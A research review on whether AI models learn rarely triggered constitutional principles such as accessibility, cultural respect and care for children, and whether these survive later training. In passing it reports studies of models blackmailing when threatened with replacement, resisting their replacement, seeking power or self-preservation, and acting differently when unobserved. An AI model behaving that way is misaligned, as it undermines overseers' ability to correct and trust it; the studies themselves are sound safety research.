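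One trait on the list, "situational attunement", is close to accessibility. It means understanding the user's actual state and constraints, then giving help in "a form they can actually use right now". A model with this trait should notice that a blind user can't use a chart. But the researchers trained this trait along with the other 14 and didn't include it among the seven they evaluated directly. Training a model without it and then testing for it would have come much closer to answering the question about rare principles.

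The amount of training also differs greatly. If the 15 traits shared the 5% equally, each would have about 333 conversations in every 100,000, all designed to test it and graded by suitable criteria. The earlier calculation for a disability principle gave 0.8 informative comparisons in 100,000, about 400 times fewer. Five percent is a small share for a developer who wants broad improvements with little training, but it would be a lot for a single rare principle. Del Pinal and colleagues' 500 safety examples per model were likewise few by industry standards but plentiful for the one category they covered.

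### An earlier result with the principles in the prompt

An older experiment did leave out principles and found that models followed them about as well as the trained ones. In 2024, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, introduced SAMI, a method for teaching a pretrained model to follow written principles without preference labels or example answers. A model first writes principles and their opposites, such as "be concise" and "be lengthy". The model in training then answers the same request under several different constitutions made from these. Training strengthens the connection between each answer and the constitution that produced it. For an answer y written under constitution c in response to request x, part of the objective is to increase

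log [probability of y given x and c ÷ average probability of y given x and each of the constitutions]

The value is high when an answer is likely under its own constitution and unlikely under the others. If a model's answers don't depend on the constitution, each answer is equally likely under every constitution, so the ratio is 1 and the value is zero.

In one experiment, the researchers used 20 principles for writing summaries, including "talk like a pirate" and "use emojis". They trained Llama 3 70B on 15 of them and left out the other five for testing. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 60% of the time for the trained principles and 63% for the left-out ones, where 50% would mean no improvement. When the models reasoned about the principles before writing, the figures were 68% and 67%.

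Every test put the principles in the prompt, so the apparently complete transfer to untrained principles did not require the model to remember them or recognize that they applied. The model had learned to do what a written principle says, and this skill works as well for new principles as for old ones. The method also relies partly on pretraining, since it assumes at least a weak initial connection between a principle and the behavior it describes.

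The result is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models can follow stated principles without this special training. Bell and colleagues got such models to follow principles with instructions alone, even principles quite unlike those emphasized in the models' original fine-tuning.

In Constitutional AI, the judge benefits from this skill, not the assistant. A capable judge can probably label a comparison about disability correctly even if its own training never covered the subject, but the assistant can't learn the principle from the judge's labels unless the prompts include cases where the principle affects which response is better.

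## Whether general good character includes the specific principle

If a developer leaves accessibility out of the training prompts, generally good character may not be enough to make an assistant look after a blind user. To follow a principle, the assistant needs the right disposition, such as a general wish to help people who are struggling. It also needs knowledge, including enough to notice that the principle applies. Where several responses would be reasonable, it also has to choose the one its developer wants.

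A model could plausibly learn a disposition from training on other subjects, but it has to get the relevant knowledge from pretraining or further teaching. Somebody also has to state which choice the model should make, because equally good people would choose differently.

| Principle | Disposition | Knowledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Wanting disabled users to get as much help as anyone else | What a screen reader can't read, and what deaf or dyslexic users need | Whether to describe every chart or wait for someone to ask |
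| Minority cultures | Not looking down on unfamiliar customs | What the customs are and what causes offense | Whether respect means deferring to a custom that seems unfair |
| Care for children | Wanting to protect a young user | Signs that the user is a child, and what suits each age | How much to tell a 13-year-old, and when to involve parents |

A rough formula shows why it matters which part is missing:

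chance of the intended response = D × K × C

D is the chance that the model is disposed to help in the relevant way. K is the chance that a model with that disposition notices the need and knows how to meet it, and C is the chance that it then picks the option the developer intended. As an invented example, suppose that for a blind user who doesn't mention being blind, D is 0.8, K is 0.1 and C is 0.7. Multiplying these gives a 5.6% chance that the model responds as intended. Raising D to 1 increases that only to 7%, while raising K to 0.9 instead increases it to about 50%. The three factors aren't fully separate, since a model that cares more may look harder for needs it would otherwise miss.

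### Less bias against disabled people

Huang and colleagues trained one model on a public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard constitution, and one of their results seems to show a rare principle working. They tested both models on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which describes a situation, leaves out the information needed to answer a question about it, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype to answer. An item might mention two job applicants, one of them in a wheelchair, and ask which one was bad at the job.

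The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions in the benchmark: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, and socioeconomic status. The decrease was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the public constitution emphasizes accessibility. The two models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad test of knowledge, so a difference in general ability can't be the reason.

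Anthropic's two published lists of principles give some reason to doubt the suggestion. No public principle mentions physical appearance or nationality, yet the public model was less biased on both. The nationality result is harder to reconcile with the suggestion, because the Standard constitution does cover nationality, in a principle against discrimination based on "national or social origin". The Standard constitution also has a principle against stereotypes, which has no direct equivalent in the public one. So a model doesn't seem to need a principle about a particular group to become less biased about it.

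Impartiality is a more likely cause. Three of the public principles ask for fair, unbiased or balanced responses, and three more concern equality or acceptance of all kinds of people. These six apply to far more prompts than the disability principle does. A model that has learned not to take sides will tend to answer that it doesn't have enough information, whether the question is about a wheelchair user or an immigrant.

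The project's test of political opinions supports this explanation. It compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group than the Standard model. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the impartiality principles. Declining more often would also lower its bias score. The public model wasn't always evasive, though. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

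Impartiality alone doesn't explain why the decrease was larger for disability. The accessibility principle may have contributed, or the Standard model may have been more biased about disability and so had more room to improve. The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it couldn't measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

Even if the accessibility principle caused the improvement, the benchmark measures stereotyping, which is mostly a matter of disposition. A model can avoid assuming that an applicant in a wheelchair is incompetent and still give a blind user an answer that depends on a picture.

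### Knowing what disabled users need

Models' knowledge of disability is uneven. *Who Gets Left Behind?* (Dash, Bangera and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 35 questions about accessibility, such as how workplaces can become more welcoming to disabled people. Another model recorded which of nine categories of disability each answer covered. Depending on the model, answers covered an average of 44% to 64% of the categories. The models that covered vision best discussed it in more than 90% of their answers, but models rarely discussed speech impairments in more than 30% of theirs.

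A kind assistant has no reason to care three times as much about blind people as about people whose speech is hard to understand, so the gap looks like a difference in what the models know or readily think of. Part of it may come from the test, since a question about the design of public spaces gives less reason to discuss speech, and a limit of 512 tokens forced the models to leave things out. The questions also asked about accessibility outright, whereas an assistant helping with a spreadsheet has to think of it unprompted.

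Supplying the missing knowledge may help a little. *AccessEval* (2025) describes a preliminary trial that added a list of assistive technologies, such as communication boards and speech-generating devices, to the prompt. Answers about hearing impairments improved in 7 of 12 test combinations. Results for vision were more mixed, probably because those answers were already more accurate. This is weak evidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if the models lacked the relevant knowledge.

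Good intentions without the knowledge to carry them out can even make things worse. Dash and colleagues cite an audit that found 540 accessibility problems in Android interfaces written by language models, and showed that explicitly asking for accessibility could increase the number of errors. But in another study they cite, ChatGPT fixed 70% of the accessibility violations in websites it had generated, so it had relevant knowledge that it hadn't used the first time. It had failed to notice the problems, and a more caring disposition might help with that if the model connected caring with checking its work.

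Some accessibility decisions also involve trade-offs. Describing every chart in words would help blind users who don't mention their blindness, but would make answers longer for everyone. Very plain language helps some readers with intellectual disabilities, but may leave out details that a specialist needs. The public constitution's disability principle favors the most accessible response, but doesn't settle either trade-off.

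### What Claude's survey answers show about culture

Choice matters even more when the principle is respect for minority cultures, because people disagree about what respect requires. The closest evidence comes from *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026), which compared Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 55 questions with the average answers from up to 90 countries in the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Countries differ widely on these questions, which cover subjects such as religion, gender roles, democracy and sexual morality. The study asked Claude each one five times.

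Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with correlations of about 0.85. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answers fell outside the range of country averages.

That last result is less striking than it sounds. Claude answered 10 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. A national average can reach 10 only if everyone surveyed answers 10, so any person who answers 10 is also outside the range of national averages. In the most accepting countries, many people must give that answer. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may exaggerate how extreme Claude is, and that the instruction to pick the option that best represented its view may have encouraged extreme answers.

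The second part of the study is more relevant to cultural respect. Pourdavood rewrote each question as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family says their 19-year-old son has just come out as gay and asks what to do. Pourdavood sent each request first without a location and then with an opening sentence saying the user was writing from one of 12 countries, including Sweden, India, Nigeria and Egypt. Another instance of Claude placed the advice on the original survey scale.

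Naming the country barely changed Claude's advice. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, roughly half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, and it wasn't statistically significant for any country. Three quarters of the comparisons showed no change. When the advice changed, it moved toward the country's average 60% of the time. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5% of its answers.

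Tolerance had evidently generalized widely in this model, which accepted all eight kinds of neighbor in the survey, including immigrants, people of another race and drug addicts. But its tolerance didn't lead it to defer to local values, and a good person might not either. A universalist would want the gay son to get the same support in Cairo as in Stockholm, while a pluralist would want the advice to take more account of the family's circumstances. Either could have good character, so a developer who prefers one approach has to specify it.

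The method can't show whether Claude used what it knew about each country. Advice to a parent in Egypt could warn about legal and social dangers to the son and still support him as firmly as before, and it would get the same score on the survey scale. A national average also gives little information about minorities within a country, whose customs a rarely triggered principle on culture is meant to protect.

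The study gives even less evidence about which part of training produced Claude's values. Pourdavood argues that a constitution may push a model to extremes because a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" always favors going further. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study had no version of Claude trained without a constitution, so it can't separate the effect of the constitution from those of pretraining and human feedback. Removing the survey instructions raised the share of refusals from 14.9% to 44.4%, but on the questions Claude answered both with and without them, its answers correlated at 0.98. The values therefore don't depend on those instructions and probably come from training, though any stage could be responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave very similar answers, but it comes from the same developer, so the comparison doesn't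 help separate the causes.

Pourdavood's examples of relevant principles don't include the Standard constitution's four about non-Western or poorer societies. If those four principles influenced Claude Sonnet 4, they didn't make its advice noticeably more deferential. Too few prompts may have been relevant to them, or principles about equality may have outweighed them on these questions. Anthropic may also have changed its constitution between 2023 and when it trained that model.

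### Care for children

Of the three principles, care for children is the closest to general good character. In the survey study, Claude was asked whether it is justifiable for parents to beat their children and chose 1 out of 10, the strongest possible disapproval. This is a small piece of evidence about the disposition, but having an opinion about children is different from treating a child well in conversation.

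A child who uses an assistant may never mention their age, so the assistant might have to infer it from a remark about a teacher, the level of the homework, or the way the child writes. It then needs to know what a child of that age can understand. The right response may also depend on a choice that parents disagree about, such as how much detail to give a 13-year-old who asks about contraception.

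The Standard constitution's principle about children shows how a principle can apply often and still train the wrong behavior. A judge can compare nearly any two responses by imagining a child reading them and picking the less objectionable one, so the principle may produce plenty of informative comparisons. But most of them would train the assistant to be mild with everyone, as in the 2022 example where a revision made the advice on shoplifting vaguer. A child who asks about self-harm needs a clear answer and help reaching a trusted adult, and a response that is only mild could leave that child worse off.

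OpenAI's experiment with 15 beneficial traits trained something closer to real care for children. One trait was "power-asymmetry awareness", which means noticing when one party has less power and helping to protect that party's agency and safety. The score for this trait on new conversations rose from 0.499 in the baseline to 0.724. The 12 domains also included education, whose description mentions developmental appropriateness. A model trained this way might well take more care with a child. But Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report results for children separately, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the trait extends to a young user who hasn't given an age.

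### Training on what is best for humanity

A constitution could rely on good character openly, by giving one general principle and leaving the model to work out the rest. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using nine wordings of a principle that amounted to "do what's best for humanity". They wanted to discourage five traits in an assistant: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for copying itself, a tendency to take risks, and insistence on having its own identity.

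The researchers trained several preference models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. The first learned from questions about the five traits, with labels based on principles written for each trait. The second learned from the same questions and response pairs, but the judge labeled them using the general principle, so any difference between these two models must come from the principles. A third used the general principle with 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

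The researchers then tested whether each preference model gave a higher score to a harmless answer than to a risky one. On some traits, the models trained on the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. They did worst on insistence on an identity, where they preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait's connection to the good of humanity is "more tenuous".

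That fits the distinction between disposition and choice. Someone who loves humanity would presumably not want an AI to seize power, but could be for or against an AI claiming its own identity. The developer had a preference about identity that the general principle didn't convey very well. Many choices about accessibility and culture are like this.

The researchers also trained an assistant through reinforcement learning, using the third preference model's broad questions and labels together with helpfulness data. Crowdworkers found this assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with the usual harmlessness principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. A version trained without the helpfulness data became evasive. Kundu and colleagues conclude that a general principle can partly replace a long list of principles, but that detailed principles give finer control over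 particular harms.

This result is old. The general principle appeared to work only in preference models with 175 billion parameters, the largest the researchers tried, and current models are much better at working out what a vague instruction implies. For rare principles, the experiment's design matters more than the model size. The researchers changed the principles but kept the prompts, so the second preference model always had questions about the traits it was meant to discourage. A rare principle has the opposite problem, because it is in the constitution but the prompts that would trigger it are missing.

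In the same experiment, with the general principle held constant, the preference model trained on the wider set of questions was consistently better at detecting ordinary harmful responses than the one trained only on questions about the five traits. The preference model trained on specific principles also learned to recognize some traits outside its training, including narcissism and psychopathy, with acceptable accuracy. But as larger models of this kind got better at recognizing such traits, they got worse at judging ordinary harmfulness.

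A general principle can also disadvantage the groups that rare principles are meant to protect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), drawing on Kundu and colleagues, warns that a model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. This may favor the perspectives best represented in that data, and developers may find the problem hard to detect before release. If most writing about good explanations assumes a sighted reader, a model that applies the general principle may still recommend a diagram to a blind user.

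### Eleven characters

Developers can also train the character directly. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open method for this in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each constitution had about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona.

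The researchers trained three small models on each constitution in two stages. In the first, a larger model answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. Training then made the small model favor the larger model's answers over its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote about its own character and held conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on 12,000 of these texts.

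To measure the change, they used a list of about 150 single-word traits, such as "supportive" and "pedantic". They gave the model two random traits, told it to adopt one without saying which, and had it answer a user's message. A judge then decided which trait the answer showed. The researchers calculated how strongly each model preferred each trait from 25,000 such answers.

The models' preferences for the desired traits rose and those for opposing traits fell, although the constitutions concentrated on the desired ones. For example, the loving constitution made models less arrogant. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of a constitution and not only its wording. The three models also became more alike. Training on the loving constitution raised the average rank correlation between their preferences from 0.44 to 0.87.

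This is good evidence that a short list can change many related traits at once. The agreement between models is weaker evidence that they acquired the same underlying character, because all three were trained on answers from the same larger model, which was also the judge. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that model's version of how a loving assistant sounds.

The traits also describe how an assistant speaks more than what it does. The researchers say that their training changes "manner over content". In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and the caring, casual and sarcastic versions all decline to help, each in its own tone. Similarly, a blind user might get a warmer answer than before but still no description of the chart.

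Good characters also differed from one another. The loving constitution and one about human flourishing both made models less arrogant, but the flourishing one produced a character more concerned with ethics and less inclined to flatter, while the loving one produced a gentler and more contemplative character. A developer who wants good character still has to choose which kind to train, and the choice could affect how the model follows rarely triggered principles. For example, a gentle assistant might be more patient with a user who struggles to read, while a more candid one might be quicker to point out that a website excludes people.

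Maiya and colleagues wrote several prompts for each statement in each constitution and had a model generate many more, which they report "greatly improves the sample-efficiency" of the first stage. This means the models needed less training data to learn the character. The researchers found it worthwhile to cover every part of the character rather than rely on it to spread without relevant prompts, but their experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a statement whose prompts they left out.

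### How far good behaviors go together

If there were a single factor behind good behavior, a model that did well on one test of alignment would tend to do well on the others, and a developer could expect a rare principle to improve along with the rest. Before they trained on beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for such a factor in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, on subjects such as deception, flattery, factual accuracy and harmful requests.

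The rank correlation between two evaluations is 1 if both put the 13 models in the same order and about zero if the orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs was 0.107. To test whether this could be chance, the scores were shuffled among the models 10,000 times, and 95% of the shuffled averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. So the evaluations do have something in common, but any two are typically only weakly correlated. Tests meant to measure the same behavior were often strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking weren't.

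They also used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of evaluations that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This combination, called the first component, explained 28.2% of the variance across the 33 evaluations. With only 13 models, some combination will always explain a good deal by chance, and in the shuffled data the first component typically explained between 15.3% and 20.8%. The real figure is clearly higher, though the component leaves most of the variation unexplained.

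A better test of the shared component is whether it predicts results that weren't used to calculate it. The researchers left out one evaluation at a time, calculated the component from the rest, and used it to predict how the models would rank on the omitted one. The average correlation between predicted and actual rank was 0.288, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The correlation fell to 0.165 when they removed the part of each score that was related to general capability, so some of the apparent shared goodness was probably general capability.

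These figures are evidence against using a model's general record to judge how it will handle a rare principle. However, the thirteen models are a small, closely related group from one company, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that group. The figures are also consistent with the broad improvements that beneficial-trait training produced. Training can improve many behaviors together even if finished models, each the product of many separate decisions, differ from one another in unrelated ways.

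The evaluations most closely tied to the shared component include tests of deception, factual accuracy, harmful flattery, professional health advice, and false claims to have had real-world experiences. Most of these involve telling the truth, so the component looks more like honesty than kindness. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't list accessibility, minority cultures or care for children among their subjects, and their analysis can't show how closely any of those would follow the rest.

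## Whether the effect survives later training and conflicting demands

Suppose a model learns to describe charts for blind users, whether from a few examples, a general concern for people or a document about the constitution. Developers usually go on to train it on mathematics, coding and ordinary chat, where accessibility hardly ever comes up. Describing a chart can also conflict with other demands, because it takes a paragraph and the user may have asked for a short answer.

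If a model can learn a rare principle from training on other topics, later training on other topics can also weaken it. In the formula for how training carries over, k is the fraction of training's effect on one prompt that carries over to another. If k is large between unrelated topics, as persona selection predicts, training on honesty can improve accessibility, but later training in the opposite direction can damage it just as easily. If k is close to zero, only accessibility prompts will teach the habit, and little other training will remove it.

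### Compassion for animals after ordinary fine-tuning

Of the values researchers have tracked through later training, concern for animals is the closest to a rarely triggered principle. *Alignment midtraining for animals* trained two copies of a small, instruction-tuned Llama model on about 2,500 items each. One copy was trained on documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results, and the other on questions with compassionate answers. A 26-question test then covered situations in farming, research and city planning. A judge model checked, among other things, whether the answers identified large-scale harm to animals that the question hadn't mentioned.

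| Later training on unrelated instructions | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large lead disappeared after 5,000 examples, far fewer than a developer would normally use. The compassion itself may have survived, but the table has no row for a model trained without animal material, so we can't tell how much of the final 52% came from the animal training. In a separate comparison, a model trained on animal documents that never mentioned humans showed more compassion toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after later fine-tuning.

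In another experiment from the same paper, conventional fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning with a general reward for helpfulness did not. The fine-tuning result conflicts with the results of Tice and colleagues, whose pretraining effects lasted through a large amount of fine-tuning. The animal compassion researchers suggest that the order of training explains the conflict, because they added documents to models that already followed instructions. But they describe the models in this experiment as starting from the base version of Llama, so the order can't be the whole explanation.

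### Stories about AI in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a much larger experiment with a mostly negative result. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI faces a choice and acts well, and a second on the same number of documents in which the AI acts badly. A third copy skipped this stage. The documents came from Tice and colleagues and included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. The researchers then trained all three copies with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

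On multiple-choice questions closely related to the training documents, the copy trained on text about good AI did best and the copy trained on text about bad AI did worst. The gaps were smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook. These two copies scored about the same on chat evaluations, except that the good-AI copy did better on a blackmail test and the bad-AI copy did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. When the researchers tested the models as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

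Scores on every chat evaluation except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, even though that training was unrelated to safety. Outside what the documents covered, the amount of reinforcement learning affected scores more than which stories a copy of the model had been trained on.

Both copies that had read about AI did at least as well as the third on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in the stories behaved. If so, a document about blind users might help just by making the subject more salient. That would be useful for a principle that models often overlook, but it would not teach the model what to do.

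The experiment is not a good test of whether explaining a principle works. The documents were stories about an AI's choices that gave some account of why it rejected the alternative, but did not explain a spec. One chat evaluation measured compliance with individual clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec, but the stories weren't written to teach those clauses. The researchers also acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

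### A constitution in a 120-billion-parameter model

The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes a study led by doctoral student Desiree Cho. Cho's team generated 394 million tokens of documents based on Anthropic's constitution, mixed them with ordinary pretraining text, and trained versions of a 120-billion-parameter model on the mixture. They tested the models right after this training, again after fine-tuning on examples of desired responses, and a third time after fine-tuning on unrelated math problems. A control model went through the same stages without the constitution documents.

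The models trained on the constitution blackmailed less than the control at every stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also kept an advantage on AI safety questions, including unfamiliar ones. Later fine-tuning on desired responses made all the models blackmail more, so the documents partly offset that increase.

Three other advantages were gone after the first round of fine-tuning. Right after document training, the models had done better than the control under two turns of pressure, when values conflicted, and on a test of whether a model behaves differently when it appears that nobody is watching.

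For rare principles, these losses matter more than the lasting improvement on blackmail. Almost any part of a constitution gives a model a reason not to blackmail people, whereas accessibility usually conflicts with a reasonable request. A user might want two sentences when describing the chart would take five. A parent might want a frank explanation of a crime in the news, but the child who will read it is eight. The documents' benefit disappeared in cases like these, where the model has to give the rare principle enough weight against a legitimate demand.

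Cho's team suggests that the documents changed the models' default behavior but did not reliably prepare them to resist pressure. The blackmail result doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since that scenario also puts the AI under pressure by threatening to replace it. The results may differ because the right answer is more obvious in some scenarios than in others. The study also didn't include a comparison model that learned the same content through fine-tuning, so it can't show that documents teach it more durably.

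### Reinforcement learning that supports the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of constitution documents lasts through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models:

- The baseline had only generic fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- Another version read the constitution documents and then had the same generic fine-tuning.
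- A third read the documents and then learned from high-quality examples of harmless behavior.
- The last read the documents and then learned from good answers to questions about its own values and beliefs.

All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness. The improvements from the documents and the high-quality conversations persisted throughout. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that combining the documents with reinforcement learning produced a better final model.

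This is good evidence that the effects of document training can survive a developer's own reinforcement learning, but the conditions were favorable. Harmlessness training rewards much of the behavior the constitution describes, so it was unlikely to undo those effects. It might do less to preserve a principle about captions, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. The researchers also report that reinforcement learning improved the model's factual recall of the constitution without improving its open-ended alignment scores, and they can't fully explain why. A model could therefore recall the passage on disability better after reinforcement learning and be no more likely to follow it.

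### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what the documents contained, whether later training supported them, and how closely the tests resembled them. The evidence is clearest for resemblance, since the effect faded as OpenAI's three groups of tests became less like the documents. But resemblance can't fully explain the results, because constitution documents reduced blackmail in both Anthropic's and Cho's experiments even though the constitution doesn't directly mention blackmail. OpenAI's good-AI copy also did better than its bad-AI copy on blackmail, so the studies disagree less on that test than their overall conclusions suggest.

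The effect of content is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail further when they added fictional stories about an AI that follows the constitution to their constitution documents. But none of these studies compared those stories with OpenAI's under the same later training. Cho's team varied the order of the constitution documents and whether they included explicit reasoning, and neither change made much lasting difference.

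The role of safety training is also unclear. OpenAI left it out to isolate the effect of the documents, while all four of Anthropic's versions received it. Experiments at Google DeepMind suggest that it helps. Researchers followed document training with fine-tuning on conversations in which the assistant displayed the desired traits. In one test, another model spent five turns trying different ways to make the trained model violate a trait. Fine-tuning on the conversations helped even on this test, and across the evaluations the documents often added to the gain. The training conversations had only one turn each, so some resistance to pressure evidently transferred to longer exchanges. But these conversations displayed the traits directly, and a rare principle may have hardly any such examples.

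### When a few examples favor something else

Baines and colleagues tested conflict more directly, in their invented world where an AI clerk assigns voyages under a charter. In this version, the clerk could instead aim to hire the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In test cases where the two aims favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a control model trained on no documents about the charter.

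The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by hiring the cheapest crew. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised this only to 17%. The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive.

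Questioning the model would not have revealed the change. With or without the conflicting examples, it recalled the charter about equally well, recited the charter's criteria when asked how to choose a crew, and expressed a similar preference for following rules over making money. A developer who checks a rare principle only by asking the model about it could miss a similar failure.

So few examples probably had such a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both aims equally well.

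By the same reasoning, a rare principle may need relatively few examples if they show the model following it over a competing aim. When the researchers gave the control model 164 examples that followed the charter at a higher price, and no documents, it followed the charter 77% of the time, up from 37%. But 164 is far more than the one or two examples that a disability principle might get by chance, and the test cases closely resembled the training examples.

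Conflicting examples could easily enter a constitution's training data by accident. A sighted person labeling responses for helpfulness may prefer the shorter of two answers about a chart, even if it leaves out the description a blind user would need. If these are the only labels that set brevity against accessibility, a few hundred of them might outweigh whatever the model has read about blind users.

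Training on documents gave more protection when Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with a spec about how an AI should regard its own replacement. They mixed responses that contradicted the spec into the training data and measured how often Qwen2.5 misbehaved. With 2% contradictory responses, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% for the model trained without them. But the first model's rate was only 6% with no contradictory responses, and it rose to 67% when 20% were contradictory, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant and did not return to its starting rate until 80% of the responses were contradictory.

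The method of later training also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model with reinforcement learning on assignments where the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the model answered without reasoning first, charter documents raised how often it followed the charter by only about 8 points over the control. When it did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway. The reward in these runs did not distinguish between following the charter and minimizing cost, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness itself. That may be why the effect of documents lasted better in Anthropic's experiment, but no one has compared the two kinds of reward directly.

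### Harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether training on beneficial traits helps a model resist attempts to make it behave badly. They first added a prompt telling the model to give poor medical guidance. The baseline's average score on five health and mental health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical guidance improved both models by about the same amount, so the training had not simply made the model less responsive to prompts.

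This selectivity is good for safety, but it may not protect a rare principle. A model that still follows reasonable requests may leave out the description of the chart when a user asks for a two-sentence answer. To measure this conflict, researchers would need to test the model with harmless instructions that compete with the principle.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. This table shows how far the models' scores fell, where higher scores are better.

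| Evaluation | Fall for a model before reinforcement learning | Fall for the model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The researchers acknowledge that the protection might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits, because the comparison model had not been through this reinforcement learning. The protection was also much weaker for the behavior that the fine-tuning targeted. A model's general character could survive later training that damages a particular habit, and accessibility depends on particular habits.

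A smaller study, *Context Awareness*, found that character training can also protect against harmful fine-tuning. It took the 11 personas from Maiya and colleagues' work on open character training and fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. After this fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B without character training gave severely misaligned answers to 7.0% of unrelated questions. All 11 personas had lower rates, including the humorous one at 4.4% and even the deliberately misaligned one at 6.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the loving persona and the one based on goodness gave no such answers in 1,200 attempts each, but the sarcastic persona did so 17.2% of the time.

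The study attributes the protection to a better grasp of context, which helps a model treat harmful examples as a narrow task rather than a guide to its own character. But it did not test a model given a similar amount of extra training on neutral material, so the extra training alone may have made the models harder to change. On the medical data, character training with a constitution about distinguishing kinds of messages, without any traits about goodness, led to severely misaligned answers about 16% of the time, compared with 13% without character training.

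The study measured whether the models became dangerous but didn't test whether they kept the traits from their constitutions. The humorous persona could have stopped joking without affecting its score. Likewise, a model could remain safe after later training but stop describing charts for blind users.

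## How to measure whether one rare principle was learned

A test on typical user requests would probably not show whether a model follows a principle about disability. If one conversation in a thousand involves disability, a random sample of 1,000 contains one such conversation on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that fails every conversation involving disability but handles all others perfectly would still pass about 99.9% of the time. Like the training set, the test set has few relevant examples because nobody chose either with the principle in mind.

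*Operationalizing Specifications, In Addition to Test Sets for Evaluating Constrained Generative Models* (2022) argues that a model can do well on average and still fail catastrophically on certain inputs, because the rare parts of its data are the hardest to learn. It recommends testing models against specifications, which state what a user wants a program to do. For a constitution, this means starting from a principle and writing prompts that trigger it.

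### Twenty prompts for every statement

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way on 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot from 2022. For each statement, GPT-4.1 generated situations where it would matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into prompts. GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and scored the answers, and the scores guided the search for more prompts. *SpecEval* kept 20 prompts per statement, so a rare principle got as many as a common one, and spread them evenly over the range of scores to draw out both good and bad answers.

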